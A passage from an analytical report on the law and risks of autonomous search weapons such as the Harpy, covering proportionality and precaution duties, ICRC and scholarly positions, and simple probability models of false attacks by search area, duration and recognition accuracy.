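Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, so with a search weapon it begins to apply after launch. This is less convincing than the argument about verification. The Protocol prohibits launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations about an attack before they know its exact target. An operator who sent Harpies over a city full of radars and apartment blocks could hardly claim that the rule did not yet apply. Sari does not suggest otherwise, and insists that operators remain bound by duties they can't complete at launch. The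 better conclusion is that the operator can make a forecast at launch, though a less complete one than the judgment a person could make about a known target.

The ICRC argues in its position paper *Selected Issues* that users must ensure every possible strike would be proportionate, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must therefore plan before launch for the worst place a target could appear. If one village in the patrol area would make a strike excessive, the operator has to exclude the village or not launch.

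Military advantage also changes over time. The ICRC accepts that an army sending loitering weapons against several radars may judge each strike in light of the whole attack on the enemy's air defences, provided the attack is a finite event with defined limits. If the purpose is to open a gap for bombers at dawn, destroying a radar at noon, after the bombers have returned, may bring much less advantage, but a Harpy still on patrol would attack the radar anyway.

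Forecasting is easiest for weapons that do not loiter. Sari cites the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who thinks that deciding proportionality at the planning stage is adequate only for autonomous weapons that carry out pre-planned missions and cannot loiter. A missile flying straight to its target area would probably meet that standard, but the Harpy would not because it loiters.

### Nobody recalls a torpedo

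Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The usual reply is that nobody has ever expected attackers to recall a torpedo, and Jensen makes the same point about missiles and field guns. On this view, the duty applies only until launch.

There is a good argument that a crew can launch a torpedo it has no link to without breaching the duty to cancel an attack. The ICRC describes that duty as doing everything feasible to cancel, and after launch the crew can do nothing. The crew would also rarely learn anything new in the few minutes the torpedo runs. If the law required the ability to cancel at every moment, it would prohibit artillery shells, and no state interprets it that way.

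The reply is weaker for longer flights. A Harpy can patrol for several hours, and its operator may well learn in that time that the attack should stop. The only reason the operator can't recall it is that the basic version has no data link.

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a commander has another suitable weapon that lets a person step in before impact, the rules may require using it. But an enemy can jam the data link that such a weapon needs, and a commander whose links do not work, or who has only the basic Harpy, can still honestly say that recall is not feasible. The limit of feasibility therefore excuses the torpedo crew almost automatically, while the Harpy's operator has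 to explain why nothing better was available.

Jensen's own account is stricter than the reply suggests. Jensen finds no duty to keep a human involved, but writes that all autonomous weapons except missiles and shells must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from their own sensors. The basic Harpy, the best-known search weapon, seems to fail this standard. It receives no such evidence from outside, and by itself it breaks off only when it loses the radar's signal.

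### The ICRC's position

The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. An autonomous weapon by definition acts without human intervention after activation, so people have to make the legal assessments before activating it. For the same reason, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It also says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must keep collecting information up to launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

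These two claims seem to conflict, since the first puts the assessments before launch and the second denies that advance instructions are enough. The ICRC reconciles them with limits on use. It wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, to limit the area and duration of each operation, and to build weapons that a person can supervise and deactivate. It would also allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people.

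A Harpy on a short patrol over an uninhabited area, with a reliable way of destroying itself, might come close to meeting the ICRC's conditions. The ICRC lists military radars among targets that are military by nature. For weapons that a person cannot deactivate, its position paper calls for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that makes them inert.

Sari objects that the ICRC's position is unstable. The ICRC lets machines perform "technical tasks", but matching a signal to a library with a set degree of confidence is part of verification, so the line between technical and legal work is hard to draw. And if only people may do the legal work, some of which must wait until the weapon has found its target, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. A few scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that result, but the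 ICRC does not.

The ICRC can reasonably answer that if the limits are tight enough that everything the weapon could match is a lawful target, a person has judged every possible strike, even without knowing which one will happen. This answer works fully in the desert valley with three known radars, but less well as the area grows and the operator knows less specifically what is in it. Sari's objection is therefore strongest against the uses that the ICRC already wants to forbid.

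### Boothby and the machine's share

Some lawyers think the law does not require a human to take the precautions. Boothby (2025), in *AI Warfare and the Law*, as quoted by Sari, calls Article 57 "agnostic" on the question. In his view, people may secure compliance in advance through planning, but where a weapon decides what to attack and nobody was in a position to secure compliance beforehand, the weapon has to make the legal determinations itself. Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, relies partly on the passive wording at the start of the rule on precautions. However, the next line refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which reads much more naturally as meaning people. Sari replies that a duty can fall on people without restricting the tools they use to carry it out, and notes that the French text is not confined to natural persons.

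Boothby's view is permissive in principle but much less so in practice. In an earlier book, also cited by Sari, Boothby thought autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to comply with the law for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places with no civilians. Boothby also wrote that commanders should send a crewed mission if it could meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one could not.

Jensen examines each clause of Article 57 and finds no requirement for human judgment. On this reading, the Article prescribes an analysis, and the standard should be the best possible application of the law rather than the best humans can manage. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) also disputes the idea that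 autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. By contrast, Lewis argues that international law presupposes human beings as its legal agents, so people must be able to understand and assess any use of AI in war.

Boulanin and colleagues leave open how far in advance people may make the assessments the law requires, and the text of Article 57 does not settle it. Jensen and Boothby are probably right that no clause expressly requires a human decision at each strike, but this does not establish that judgment at launch is enough. If nobody has verified the particular target, their defence of a search weapon depends on the weapon completing the verification competently after launch. The defence of the torpedo is different, because its crew had finished verifying the target before firing and needed the torpedo only to hit the right submarine. Someone who cites torpedoes in support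 of a search weapon still has to show that the weapon's software can complete the verification.

Sari accepts this burden and holds that people can delegate even all four parts, but only to a system that can verify targets to the required certainty, and only if the military benefit outweighs the likely harm of leaving people out. If people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal. A machine can also comply with the presumption that doubtful objects are civilian by holding fire whenever a match falls below the set level. Damian Copeland, another lawyer whom Sari cites, doubts that this is enough, because words such as "doubt" and "recognise" seem to describe human thinking.

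### Three ways to comply

Sari sees three ways for an attacker to meet the duties that remain after launch, but each requires giving up something that made autonomous weapons attractive.

The attacker can bring a person back into the decision after launch. When the weapon finds a possible target, it sends its sensor data to an operator, who judges the target and its surroundings. The Harop can work this way, with an operator picking the target from its live video. This is the most reliable way to judge proportionality with present technology, but it slows the attack and needs a working data link. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts that link when the operator needs it.

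Alternatively, the attacker can leave the remaining judgments to the weapon. This keeps the speed and needs no link, but according to Sari, nearly everyone agrees that current AI can't make the value judgments that proportionality requires. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2025) explains that programmers must turn qualitative judgments into quantitative ones before a machine can apply them. Someone would have to set in advance the number of civilian deaths that destroying a radar would justify, in circumstances nobody has yet seen. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, doubts that the precise labels a system would need to learn from can exist, because the law may be deliberately vague.

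The last option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that no proportionality judgment is needed. The software would be much simpler, because detecting people is easier than deciding whether their deaths would be excessive. But this severely limits the weapon's usefulness, since an enemy could protect a radar by parking it near houses. Avoiding civilian objects would be harder than avoiding civilians, because few inhabited places lack a road, a wall or a power line that an explosion might damage. The weapon can also break off only for things it can sense, and the Harpy's seeker could not detect people standing beside a radar antenna.

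## How do larger search areas, longer searches and harder recognition change the risk?

Sari would let people delegate verification only to a weapon that can do it with the required certainty. How often a search weapon makes verification errors depends partly on its software and partly on how much ground it covers and how long it stays in the air. American military researchers calculated the effect of search area more than twenty years ago, when the Pentagon was developing several munitions that find their own targets.

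### How errors add up over an area

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) sets out the standard model. Jacques, a US Air Force officer, had managed a demonstration programme for such a weapon. The model starts with the number of confusable objects per square kilometre, meaning objects close enough to a target in size or shape that the software might mistake them for one. Multiplying this density by the chance of mistaking any one of them gives the false attack rate, *a*, the expected number of attacks on non-targets per square kilometre searched.

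If a weapon searches *A* square kilometres that contain no real target, the chance that it attacks something else is

1 − exp(−*aA*)

where exp is the exponential function and exp(−*aA*) is the chance of covering the whole area without a false match. While the risk is small, doubling the area roughly doubles it. Over very large areas the risk levels off near certainty, because the weapon has probably attacked something already.

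The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a stretch of countryside has 0.5 confusable objects per square kilometre, mostly lorries and farm machines, and the software mistakes each one for a target 2 per cent of the time. The false attack rate is then 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 per square kilometre, or one false attack for every 100 square kilometres searched.

A real target lowers the risk, because the weapon may find it first and destroy itself in the attack. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, give the formula for a single target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. If the software recognises the target with probability *P*, the chance of a false attack is

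1 − *P*(1 − exp(−*aA*))/(*aA*) − (1 − *P*)exp(−*aA*)

The first amount subtracted is the chance of hitting the target, and the second is the chance of finishing the search without attacking anything. With *P* at 90 per cent, the example gives these chances of attacking a non-target:

| Area searched | No target present | One target present | No target present, software ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
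| 2 square km | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 square km | 63.2% | 39.4% | 9.5% |

The software is the same in both rows of the first two columns. An operator might accept a one-in-fifty risk of attacking the wrong thing when the weapon searches a few fields, but the same weapon is more likely than not to do so if it searches 100 square kilometres that contain no target. With software that makes a tenth as many mistakes, the risk over the larger area is still nearly one in ten.

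The risk also depends on whether there is a target in the search area at all, which the operator of a search weapon often doesn't know. If the 100 square kilometres held ten targets on average instead of one, then by Kish and colleagues' formula for scattered targets, the chance of a false attack would be 10 per cent. The most dangerous launch is therefore one based on bad intelligence, over an area that the enemy has already left. A crew that fires at a frigate while an aircraft is watching it rarely has this problem.

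A weapon's false attack rate depends on where it searches as well as on its recognition software, so no manufacturer can give a single rate for it. Jacques compares looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with looking for a command van near a motorway junction, where far more vehicles resemble the target. Someone has to estimate the number of similar vehicles before launch, and that estimate matters as much as the quality of the software.

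### The price of a stricter match

Requiring a closer match to the target profile reduces false attacks but increases missed targets.

A weapon's most effective setting can be much more dangerous than one that is nearly as effective. In one example by Kish and colleagues, which uses an assumed sensor, a weapon searches for one target among about 25 objects that it could mistake for the target. At the threshold that gives the best chance of success, it hits the target 53.5 per cent of the time and a non-target 31.8 per cent of the time. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent, the weapon avoids more than a third of the false attacks, and its chance of hitting the target falls only to 48.3 per cent.

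The same researchers also let the threshold vary during the flight. With no cap on false attacks, the best strategy is to become steadily less selective, ending in what they call a "go for broke" tactic. A false attack forfeits the chance of finding the real target later, but almost none of that chance remains by the end of the search, so attacking a doubtful match loses little. This is a problem for relying on human judgment at launch, because the weapon would be least selective when the operator's assessment was oldest. A strict cap makes the best threshold almost constant, and in their example varying it improved success by at most 3.4 per cent.

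### Where the model breaks down

The model depends on three assumptions that may not hold: that confusable objects are spread evenly, that the software's errors are independent, and that the weapon has one warhead.

Vehicles are concentrated in towns, so the average density of confusable objects can misstate the risk in a particular search area. Suppose that all 50 confusable objects in the 100 square kilometres are in one town covering five square kilometres. The average is still 0.5 per square kilometre, but the density in the town is 10. A weapon that searches two square kilometres of the town has a 33 per cent chance of a false attack, compared with the 2 per cent calculated from the average density. A weapon that searches the surrounding fields has almost no chance of one. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) gives a similar warning about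 networks of radars that interfere with one another. In its example, the average false-alarm probability is 0.29, but a fifth of the radars have a probability of 0.6 or more, while the best fifth achieve 0.005. It advises engineers to design for the bad cases instead of the average.

Errors are not independent if the software has trouble with a particular kind of object. If it always mistakes one model of tractor for a rocket launcher, it may be safe in a district where nobody owns that tractor and almost certain to attack one by mistake in a district where the tractor is common. An operator in either district could not rely on an error rate averaged over both.

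The single warhead limits the damage because the weapon destroys itself in its first attack. A weapon with many submunitions, or a drone that drops several small bombs, can attack more than once. In the example, a weapon that kept searching after each attack would have a 26 per cent chance of making at least two false attacks over 100 square kilometres.

### How quickly a launch decision goes out of date

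The person who fires assesses the situation as it was when somebody last looked. Suppose that events which would overturn the assessment, such as a bus parking beside a radar, happen at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that none has happened after *t* hours is

exp(−*rt*)

Search theory uses the same kind of formula. Phalanx (2022), a magazine on military operations research, quotes Koopman's 1946 result that a continuous search detects its object with probability 1 − exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate of detection. Koopman's result requires the search to take place "under unchanging conditions", and so does the model of an ageing assessment.

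If *r* is 0.5, another invented figure, one such event happens every two hours on average. The operator's reasons for launching then have a 96 per cent chance of still being true after five minutes, about the length of a HARM's flight. After two and a half hours, the patrol time that Brookings gives for the Harpy, the chance is 29 per cent. These figures do not give the chance of an unlawful attack, since the Harpy may never go near the bus.

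The rate varies widely between places. On the open sea, ships are few and slow, and a patrol aircraft can see one coming long before it reaches the search area. In a town, people and vehicles move about constantly, and a wall or street corner can hide them until they are next to the target. If we invent rates of 0.05 per hour at sea and 5 per hour in a town, an assessment at sea has an 88 per cent chance of still holding after two and a half hours, while one in a town has a 66 per cent chance after five minutes. A short flight over a town can therefore be harder to justify than a long search at sea.

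The rate of disqualifying events also rises with the area, because the operator of a search weapon has made a judgment about all of it. If such an event happens 0.005 times per hour in an average square kilometre, it happens 0.5 times per hour somewhere in 100 square kilometres, but only 0.01 times per hour in two square kilometres. After two and a half hours, the assessment of the smaller area would still have a 98 per cent chance of being valid. The expected number of events is proportional to the area multiplied by the search time, so lengthening the search adds more of them when the area is larger.

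A constant rate is a crude assumption. Roads fill up at the end of the working day, and a ceasefire may begin at a scheduled hour. The first strike also changes the situation, since rescuers may come to the site and other radar crews may move. A careful operator can time the launch to allow for the predictable changes, which is one reason a limit on duration is useful even if nobody can measure *r*.

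Governments seem to reason in much the same way. Boulanin and colleagues call autonomous weapons "time-delay weapons by definition" and report that most states won't say in the abstract how early an operator may make the legal assessment. The prevailing view is that the assessment can come earlier in a static or controlled place, but must come closer to the use of force when the surroundings are changeable or civilians are likely to be present.

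### What a signature proves

A sensor reading is good evidence of a lawful target if lawful targets usually produce it and other things rarely do. By this standard, a fire-control radar's emission is the best signature that self-guided weapons use, although both sides may have the same type of radar. A ship's size is much weaker evidence, since it rules out fishing boats and waves but not tankers.

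A tank is military by nature, so recognising its shape is strong evidence that it is a military objective. A pickup truck becomes a military objective only through its use, which may change in an afternoon while its shape stays the same. States and experts consulted by Boulanin and colleagues thought that armies could probably rely more on technical indicators for objects that are military by nature than for, say, a school that soldiers have temporarily turned into a headquarters.

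An enemy can also copy a target's shape. In January 2026 a Russian drone flew 200 kilometres and struck a fake F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian air base, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026). A dummy on an air base probably endangers few civilians, but the episode shows that a convincing outline is weak evidence that a target is real.

Conduct is the hardest evidence to interpret. A civilian may be a lawful target while taking part in the fighting, and a soldier is protected while surrendering, so the same person's status can change within seconds. A man carrying a long object across a field could be a fighter with a launcher or a farmer with a pipe. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states think that markers such as height, age and gait can help determine whether someone is a combatant, but other states and many campaigners disagree. Boulanin and colleagues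 think that such markers alone are arguably not enough to meet the law's requirements.

Software can also mistake appearance for evidence of intent. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) had three small general-purpose AI models direct defensive drones in a simulation and showed them pictures of civilian and hostile drones. Each model confused the two at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a civilian drone "antagonistic" because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", features that have nothing to do with hostility. Larger models would probably do better, but a picture of a common quadcopter does not show who is flying it or why.

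The likelihood that a match is correct also depends on what else is in the area. If software recognises 90 per cent of targets and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for them, 98 per cent of its matches are correct on a road where half the vehicles are targets. Weapons built for tank columns were meant for roads like this. Where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, only 31 per cent of matches are correct, because false matches from the many civilian vehicles outnumber true matches from the few targets.

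### How recognition holds up in unfamiliar places

Recognition software usually scores well on images that resemble its training images. Several tests published in 2026 measured how much of that performance remains when the location or appearance changes.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. The network identified the right type in 96.8 per cent of new images from the places used in training, but in 22.8 per cent of images from other places. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

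The network had partly learned the background instead of the vehicle. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle, the network still identified the right type in 75.6 per cent of images from familiar places, but in only 6.9 per cent of images from new ones. Blanking out the background raised its accuracy in new places to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing errors there. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in new places and relied even more on the background in familiar ones.

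A gap in the library caused a different kind of error. For a few vehicle types, the network was tested from an angle missing from its library. It recognised them 22.4 per cent of the time when the library had no images of any vehicle from close to that angle. Its score fell to 9.0 per cent when the library included most of the other types from that angle, because it labelled most of the missing types as ones that were included. All the vehicles were civilian, so applying this result to weapons is an extrapolation, but a library with many pictures of tanks and few of local farm machines could lead a weapon to mistake a farm machine for a tank. A weapon has an easier task than naming one type out of 40, though, since it could hold fire whenever the match was poor.

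Recognition also becomes harder when the target itself is camouflaged. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of software trained on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its score on a standard measure of finding and naming objects, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 when the vehicles were camouflaged. Adding AI-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training raised the score to 69.9. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible, and the difficulty was telling similar armoured vehicles apart. The result is therefore better evidence that camouflage disrupts recognition than that it would make a weapon attack a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

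Soldiers may already be exploiting this weakness. In June 2026 Russian military trucks appeared with zebra stripes, which experts thought were probably meant to confuse computer vision rather than human eyes. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said an unfamiliar pattern may reduce recognition if developers have not trained their software on anything similar, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

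Recognition accuracy also varies between recordings from a single war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga et al., 2026) tested a general-purpose recognition model on vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81 per cent correctly in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third, depending on video quality. Tests on only the first and third would have made it look fairly reliable.

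The lowest scores come from software with no military training. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available models on 3,316 frames of new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The models only had to find people and vehicles, without distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones. The best scored 29.3 per cent, and on a stricter measure none exceeded 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air. The scoring method explains part of the shortfall, since a model could lose marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew. Manufacturers train their weapons on military pictures, so the study measures how models perform without that training, not how any weapon in service performs.

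*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints (2026)* tested software small enough to run on a drone. It found that colour cameras rarely detect a person who is still or partly hidden, and that benchmark scores did not carry over to the field. It also describes an earlier system that found 38 of 42 hidden people in field experiments by combining many overlapping images. People sheltering from an attack tend to keep still and out of sight, so a weapon that breaks off whenever it detects civilians may fail to detect them and continue its attack.

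None of these experiments tested a fielded weapon, and armies do not publish such tests. But the experiments show that a score from one setting can be a very poor guide to performance in another. A person launching a weapon with learned recognition therefore has to know whether the search area resembles the places where engineers trained and tested the software, which no torpedo crew needed to know.

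### When every copy makes the same mistake

Ten weapons with the same software will probably classify a van the same way if their sensors view it from the same angle, whereas ten soldiers looking at it may come to different conclusions.

Jacques shows how this happens even in a simple model. Suppose an area contains three kinds of object, which the software mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, and the average over all the objects is 10 per cent. If one munition mistakes an object for a target, that object is more likely to be of the most confusing kind, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake is 14.5 per cent instead of 10. Jacques assumes that encounters with a given kind of object are independent, but identical software processing nearly identical images would repeat its errors more often than that.

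Shared errors change how false attacks are distributed, but not their average number. Suppose ten weapons each pass a different bus of the same model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking it by mistake. If the errors are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one attack and almost no chance of more than two. If the errors are fully shared, there is a 98 per cent chance that none of the weapons attacks and a 2 per cent chance that all ten do.

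Trials can easily miss a fault of the second kind. Firing 100 copies at the same few vehicles on a test range mostly repeats one test 100 times, and if none of the vehicles is the type that triggers the fault, the results will look excellent. Retraining does not necessarily remove the fault. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points, and each time the pretrained one relied more on the background. Alblas and colleagues are trying to automatically find groups of pictures that a model gets wrong for the same reason, but conclude that their method is not yet ready to replace human inspection.

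A designer might require a second weapon to confirm each target before either attacks. In the invented example, if the two weapons' errors were independent, confirmation would cut the chance of mistaking an object for a target from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, and the risk over 100 square kilometres from 63.2 per cent to 2.0 per cent. The chance of recognising a real target would also fall, from 90 per cent to 81. If the second weapon repeated half of the first one's errors, the risk would fall only to 39 per cent. Confirmation can also help the attacker. In one of Jacques's simulations with a high false attack rate, it raised the chance of destroying the target from 14.3 to 37.5 per cent.

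A different kind of sensor is a better check on the first than a duplicate would be. In a study of disguised vessels, *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a printed pattern made camera software miss some boats, but they still appeared on radar, and the mismatch served as a warning. Two sensors can still agree about an object and both be wrong about its status. For example, a camera and a radar could both identify a lorry without detecting that it was full of refugees.

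### Five weapons compared

The three sources of risk combine differently in different weapons.

| Weapon and use | Area searched | Age of the human assessment at impact | What the weapon matches | What else could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo fired at a submarine the crew has found | Small, around a known target | Minutes | Propeller noise | Few things at depth, but many ships on the surface |
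| HARM fired at a radar that is emitting | Very small | Minutes | A radar signal | A friendly or neutral radar of the same type |
| Harpy on patrol | Large | Up to hours | A radar signal | Any listed radar that switches on, whoever owns it |
| Drone holding a target its pilot has marked | Almost none | Seconds to about two minutes | The marked object's image | Something similar that crosses its path |
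| Drone searching an area for vehicles or people | Large | Minutes or longer | Shape or appearance | Civilian vehicles, decoys and people |

The Harpy searches a wide area for a long time, but it looks for something few civilians own. The locked drone relies on a poor signature, but this matters much less because a person has just looked at the target. The drone only has to distinguish the marked object from whatever is beside it for a short time, rather than from everything in a district.

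The area-searching drone covers a large area, as the Harpy does, but it recognizes targets by shape and heat, which are much easier to confuse than the radar signals the Harpy detects. The people who launched it may not have seen any target. Search times vary, and a short search would reduce the risk considerably. Sensor-fuzed shells also rely on shape and heat, but they search an area the size of a few football pitches for a few seconds.

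In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that sensor-based targeting on weapons that can travel farther and stay airborne longer makes it less predictable where, when and against whom an army uses force. They want states to limit the duration and area of each mission.

### Is there a threshold?

The formulas contain no threshold above which a search is too large. The risk is slightly higher over 11 square kilometres than over 10, and an assessment is slightly less reliable after an hour than after 59 minutes. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports general agreement in the literature that autonomy is also a spectrum.

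However, the risk can jump when a search area crosses the boundary of a town or reaches a shipping lane. It also changes in kind when the area grows to include a second object that fits the target profile. While there is only one, the operator only has to know whether the weapon will find it. Once there are two, the operator's approval has to cover both, because the weapon determines which one it attacks.

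Even if risk rises gradually, a government can also set a cutoff by deciding how much risk it will accept. If it limited the risk of a false attack to 5 per cent with no target present, the weapon could search about five square kilometres of the hypothetical countryside. In the crowded town, with 10 confusable objects per square kilometre, it could search only a quarter of a square kilometre. A single maximum area for every weapon and place would therefore be too strict for the desert or too lax for the town. A limit on the expected number of false attacks would fit the risk better, but inspectors could hardly check it, whereas a boundary on a map and a time limit are easy to write into an order.

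### Can better sensors make up for larger areas?

In the search model, better recognition software can offset the risk of a larger search area. The risk depends only on the product of density, error rate and area, so software that makes a tenth as many mistakes can search ten times as much ground at the same risk. To search 100 square kilometres as safely as two, the software in the invented example would have to cut its error rate from one mistake in 50 objects (2 per cent) to one in 2,500 (0.04 per cent). Recognition software has improved quickly, and a gain of that size may be possible.

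Better sensors also help with longer searches. By the time a Harpy-like weapon finds a target, the operator's information is hours old, but the weapon's sensor data is current. A sensor that could recognise an ambulance that arrived after launch would make up for part of what the operator could not foresee. This is probably the best argument for letting a capable weapon search for longer.

In the model, the error rate stays fixed as the area grows, but a larger area is likely to contain more kinds of ground, buildings and vehicles, including some unlike anything in the training pictures. In Shaya's experiment, moving to new places raised the error rate about 24 times, from 3.2 to 77.2 per cent, which would more than cancel a tenfold improvement measured on familiar ground. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting pictures from the search area beforehand, if they can get them and if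 the enemy doesn't change its vehicles' appearance in the meantime.

Better recognition also does not prevent attacks on objects that match the target profile perfectly but are not lawful targets, such as a gun on a war memorial or a tank whose crew is surrendering. If there is one such object per 100 square kilometres and the weapon attacks it every time it finds it, the false attack rate is 0.01 per square kilometre, as in the original example. Searching 100 square kilometres with no lawful target then carries the same 63.2 per cent risk. To prevent these attacks, someone would have to know about the memorial and leave it out of the search area, or see that the crew is surrendering in time to call off the attack.
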